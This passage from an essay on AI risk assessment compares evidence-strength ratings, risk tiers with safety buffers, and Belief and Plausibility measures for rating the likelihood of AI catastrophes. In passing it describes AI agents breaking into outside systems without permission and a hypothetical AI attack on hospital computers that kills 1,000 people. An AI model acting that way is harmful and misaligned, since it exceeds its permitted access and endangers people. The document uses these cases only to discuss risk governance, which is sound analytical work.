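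A more serious objection is that assessors may not be able to tell the levels apart. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* notes that extra risk levels give finer distinctions but can make the final estimate less accurate when data are limited. The reference examples that Wisakanto and colleagues provide to help assessors contain mistakes even about poker and dice, where anyone can calculate the probabilities exactly, which is not true of an AI disaster. They list a straight flush in poker as more likely than four of a kind, but the chances are about 1 in 70,000 and 1 in 4,000 respectively. Rolling a double six three times in a row has a chance of 1 in 46,656, which is two levels less likely than the scale shows.

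The three-step calculation for the running example gave rates from once in 5,400 years to once in 7.4 years, depending on the inputs. Over five years, these rates cover likelihood levels 5 to 8 and risk levels 4 to 7. An assessor who writes down a single level therefore claims more precision than the evidence allows. But a scale with fewer levels would only hide the uncertainty, and assessors can often distinguish a chance of a few per cent from one in a million even if they cannot choose between neighbouring levels.

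### A separate rating for the strength of evidence

An assessor can instead keep the ordinary likelihood bands and add a rating for the strength of the evidence behind each estimate. Derbyshire and Aven (2024), in *Out of sight but still in mind*, argue that nobody should dismiss a severe event because of a low probability based on scant knowledge. Their example is the British government's decision in February 2020 not to impose a strict Covid quarantine immediately. The decision relied partly on an estimate, based partly on Chinese data, of how many hospital patients would need intensive care. Italian data then suggested that the estimate was too low.

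Goerlandt and Reniers (2017), in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, examine a set of criteria that Aven developed with Roger Flage. The evidence is weak if at least one of these conditions holds:

- People do not understand the event well, or the models of it are missing or predict poorly.
- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
- Data are missing or unreliable.
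- Experts disagree.

Evidence is strong only if the event is well understood, the models are accurate, the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data and experts broadly agree. Evidence between weak and strong is medium.

The running example would be rated "band 1, weak evidence", because there are no data on such disasters and experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by factors of hundreds. A well-studied risk with the same frequency could be rated "band 1, strong evidence", so readers of the register could tell a careful estimate from a guess.

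Aven and others have also suggested moving a risk up one category when the evidence is medium or weak. Suppose an AI developer calls matrix scores below 8 "low" and reports only medium and high risks to its board. The running example scores 5, which is low, but the weak evidence moves it up to medium, so the developer reports it to the board. Anthropic's decision to raise its misalignment rating in August 2026 followed similar reasoning.

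Goerlandt and Reniers object that this rule raises almost every rating. Each of the four kinds of evidence can be strong, medium or weak, and 80 of the 81 possible combinations raise the rating. With three risk categories and three strengths of evidence, five of the nine pairings end up high and only one stays low. A medium risk with weak evidence also gets the same rating as a high risk with strong evidence, although the two may need different responses.

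The 81 combinations are not equally common, and a register of burst pipes and back injuries may have good evidence for many entries. The objection is more serious for catastrophes that have never happened. Nearly all of them have weak evidence, so they move up together and their order stays the same. The rule also counts uncertainty twice if the assessor's probability is already an average over several possible rates, but it is more useful when the register contains only the most likely band.

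The criteria can also produce odd results. If an analyst has strong data, expert agreement and good assumptions but no model, the evidence counts as strong. Adding a crude model makes it weak, so the analyst would get a better rating by leaving the model out. Aven later specified that the criteria apply only when they are relevant. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that an analyst with no data could then either call the evidence weak or decide that the data criterion is irrelevant and call the evidence strong. Any organisation that uses the criteria for events that have never been observed needs to rule out the second reading.

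Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, suggest a more gradual adjustment. Their paper came out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They would sort AI systems into tiers by risk, each with its own required safeguards, and add a safety buffer that grows with the likely error in the estimate. Suppose a tier starts at a 5% chance of disaster in five years and a system's estimated risk is 2.5%. If the estimate could be too low by a factor of 1.5, the true figure is at most 3.75%, and the system stays below the limit. If it could be too low by a factor of three, the true figure could be 7.5%, and the system goes into the higher tier. They also want larger buffers in the higher tiers, where mistakes do more harm. This avoids moving every risk by the same amount, but someone still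 has to estimate the size of the error.

An organisation could also keep the likelihood rating unchanged and show the strength of the evidence beside it. Denmark's national risk profile does not rate the strength of its evidence, according to *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile* (Taarup, 2025). Taarup finds that the experts' opinions tend to be more accurate for common events such as severe weather and more speculative for terrorism, nuclear accidents and solar storms. Without an evidence rating, organisations that base their plans on the profile may give both kinds of opinion the same weight.

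Derbyshire and Aven would also have a risk assessment state what the assessors need to know but don't, and how their knowledge and ignorance may change over time. In the running example, one unknown is how many people will seriously try to cause mass deaths with AI. A new model could make last year's answer out of date, which is a reason to give each rating an expiry date.

### Intervals, Belief and Plausibility

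A range of likelihoods is another way to show uncertainty. With the inputs from the three-step calculation, the entry for the running example would be "bands 1 to 3". Lohn wants Belief and Plausibility to measure how much evidence there is for or against a disaster, which a range does not show.

Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank and the other four could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. A reasonable probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides the person has seen, but this assumes the unseen sides are similar to the seen ones. If each unseen side is equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability is 5/12. Belief and Plausibility require no assumption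 about the unseen sides.

For a catastrophe, Lohn uses three numbers that add up to 1: confidence that it will happen, confidence that it will not, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the confidence that it will happen, and Plausibility is that confidence plus the ignorance. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two.

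Suppose an assessor's numbers for the running example over the next ten years are 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. The probability is 0.01/0.20, or 5%, which corresponds to once in 200 years. Belief is 1% and Plausibility is 81%. If these were ordinary probabilities, Belief would fall in band 1 and Plausibility in band 3.

The same probability can stand for very different states of knowledge. In the study of people who were sceptical or concerned about AI, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%. The three numbers behind that estimate could be 0.25 for Belief, 0.75 for the evidence against and 0 for ignorance, or they could be 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which is almost all ignorance. Lohn shows that the two groups could even have the same Belief, 0.0005, although their probabilities differ 250-fold. They would agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, but disagree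 about the evidence against it and how much is unknown.

Lohn doubts this explains the whole gap. The concerned group were influenced by cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. This suggests the two groups also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe. To find out, researchers would have to ask people separately how strong they think the evidence is on each side.

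The main difficulty is deciding what to do when Belief and Plausibility are far apart. Sometimes the gap does not matter. The $50 million safeguard discussed earlier is worth its cost if the chance of a disaster is above 0.5%, and even the Belief is 1%. But suppose the company could get the same reduction in risk only by delaying a release, at a cost of $1 billion. That is 20 times the cost of the safeguard, so the delay is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%, which lies between Belief and Plausibility. The company would then delay the release if it acted on Plausibility but not if it acted on Belief.

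Always acting on Plausibility is not a good rule, because an event with no evidence either way has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 100%. A decision-maker who always acted on Belief would ignore such an event. They could use the 5% probability instead, which favours releasing the model, but then Belief and Plausibility would not affect the decision. Those two numbers are more helpful for deciding what to investigate. If most of the 81% comes from ignorance about whether the safeguards work, the company could test them before it decides.

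Combining several experts' answers adds another difficulty. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on which mathematical rule the analyst uses.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
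| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule removes the conflict between the experts and rescales what is left, while Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance. When neither expert admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule is equivalent to starting from even odds, so any answer below 50% counts as evidence against a catastrophe. The 4.2% is therefore lower than either expert's own figure. Even odds are a poor starting point for a rare event, because an expert who began at one in 1,000 and reached 15% after studying the subject has found evidence for a catastrophe.

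Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a third rule that is closer to an average. Lohn accepts that the rules can produce strange results and that none is always best. The aim is to describe uncertainty more clearly, but Belief and Plausibility may turn out to be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice estimating.

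Lohn also hopes decision-makers will find the terms easy to use because they are everyday words. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that gives a reason to doubt this. They asked 264 degree-educated native English speakers to give high and low values for future Covid deaths in England and British house prices.

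The participants, recruited through an online platform, were not specialists in either subject. Some were asked for "surprising" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "probable" ones. "Surprising" produced the widest ranges on both topics. "Plausible" and "probable" produced similar ranges for Covid deaths, and for house prices the "plausible" ranges were only somewhat wider than the "probable" ones.

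People asked how plausible a catastrophe is may therefore answer as if they had been asked how probable it is. The experiment did not test Lohn's technical definition, and experts might be better at separating the two ideas. Lohn also suggests asking how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is, which avoids the word "plausible".

### Taking catastrophes out of the likelihood ranking

An organisation can also consider catastrophes whatever their likelihood rating. The simplest change is to add "unknown" to the likelihood scale. A team can then admit that it has no good estimate, but a matrix cannot multiply "unknown" by a severity level, so the organisation has to specify how to handle risks with that rating.

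One option is to use the highest band that the record cannot rule out. Four years without an AI disaster give an upper limit of 0.75 a year, which is band 4, so the running example would score 20 out of 25. That would rank it above almost everything else in the register only because the record is short. Under a more moderate option, the team would leave the score blank, name someone to investigate and set a deadline for replacing "unknown" with an estimate or a range. Without a deadline, teams could choose "unknown" to avoid estimating.

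Under mandatory review, the assessor still chooses a likelihood band, but every risk above a certain severity goes to the board. The running example would stay in band 1 with a score of 5, and the board would discuss it anyway. The severity limit has to be high enough to keep ordinary fatal accidents from filling the board's list. A limit of 1,000 deaths would produce a much shorter list than the US Department of Defense's "Catastrophic" category, which starts at one death.

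Caputo and colleagues would keep numerical estimates where possible, as in cybersecurity, where there are many recorded attacks and minor harm will probably appear before major harm. Where the numbers are too uncertain, they would use a set of representative scenarios. A scenario that has fully come true would be in the top tier, and partial versions could be in lower ones. If scenarios are also unworkable, they would base the tiers on what the AI system can do.

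In the running example, the top tier could be an attack by AI agents on hospital computers that kills 1,000 people. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 might count as a partial version, since the agents entered outside systems without permission but nobody died. That would already put the risk above the lowest tier, although a frequency scale would still allow band 1. If a system reached the top tier only after the scenario had come true, safeguards tied to that tier would come too late to prevent the first disaster, so the strictest safeguards have to start at a lower tier.

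The strongest objection to all these rules is that a board could have to consider any disaster someone can imagine. People usually ignore far-fetched scenarios because they are unlikely, and without that reason a board could spend its meetings on hundreds of them. People could also invent a catastrophe to block a project they dislike.

Taarup reports that Denmark's risk profile can include a type of incident even if nothing similar has ever happened or harmed Denmark, provided experts judge that it could happen within the next five years. This test would exclude an invasion from another planet but could admit the running example. Taarup objects that what counts as plausible depends on whom the authorities trust, so the profile may include too many threats of one kind and too few of another. A five-year limit could also exclude a hazard that is small now but growing quickly.

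Besides an expert's opinion, an organisation could require anyone who proposes a catastrophe for review to describe the steps that would lead to it, say which of them have already happened, and name an observation that would make it less likely. It could review similar scenarios together, just as a hospital preparing for mass casualties does not need a separate plan for every possible cause. A review commits the organisation to little, since the board can spend an hour on a risk and decide to do nothing.

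Such tests could exclude the events that the rules are meant to catch, because people judge plausibility partly by what has happened before. The experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues suggests that a team could first ask for surprising outcomes, which would widen the list, and only then ask for the steps and evidence behind each one.

Likelihood still matters after the review. If ten catastrophes pass the tests and the organisation can afford safeguards against three, it has to compare how likely they are, how much harm they would do and how much each safeguard would help. A rough comparison may be enough, especially if one safeguard works against several catastrophes. Leaving likelihood out of the first stage ensures that someone makes this comparison, but it does not provide the missing estimates.
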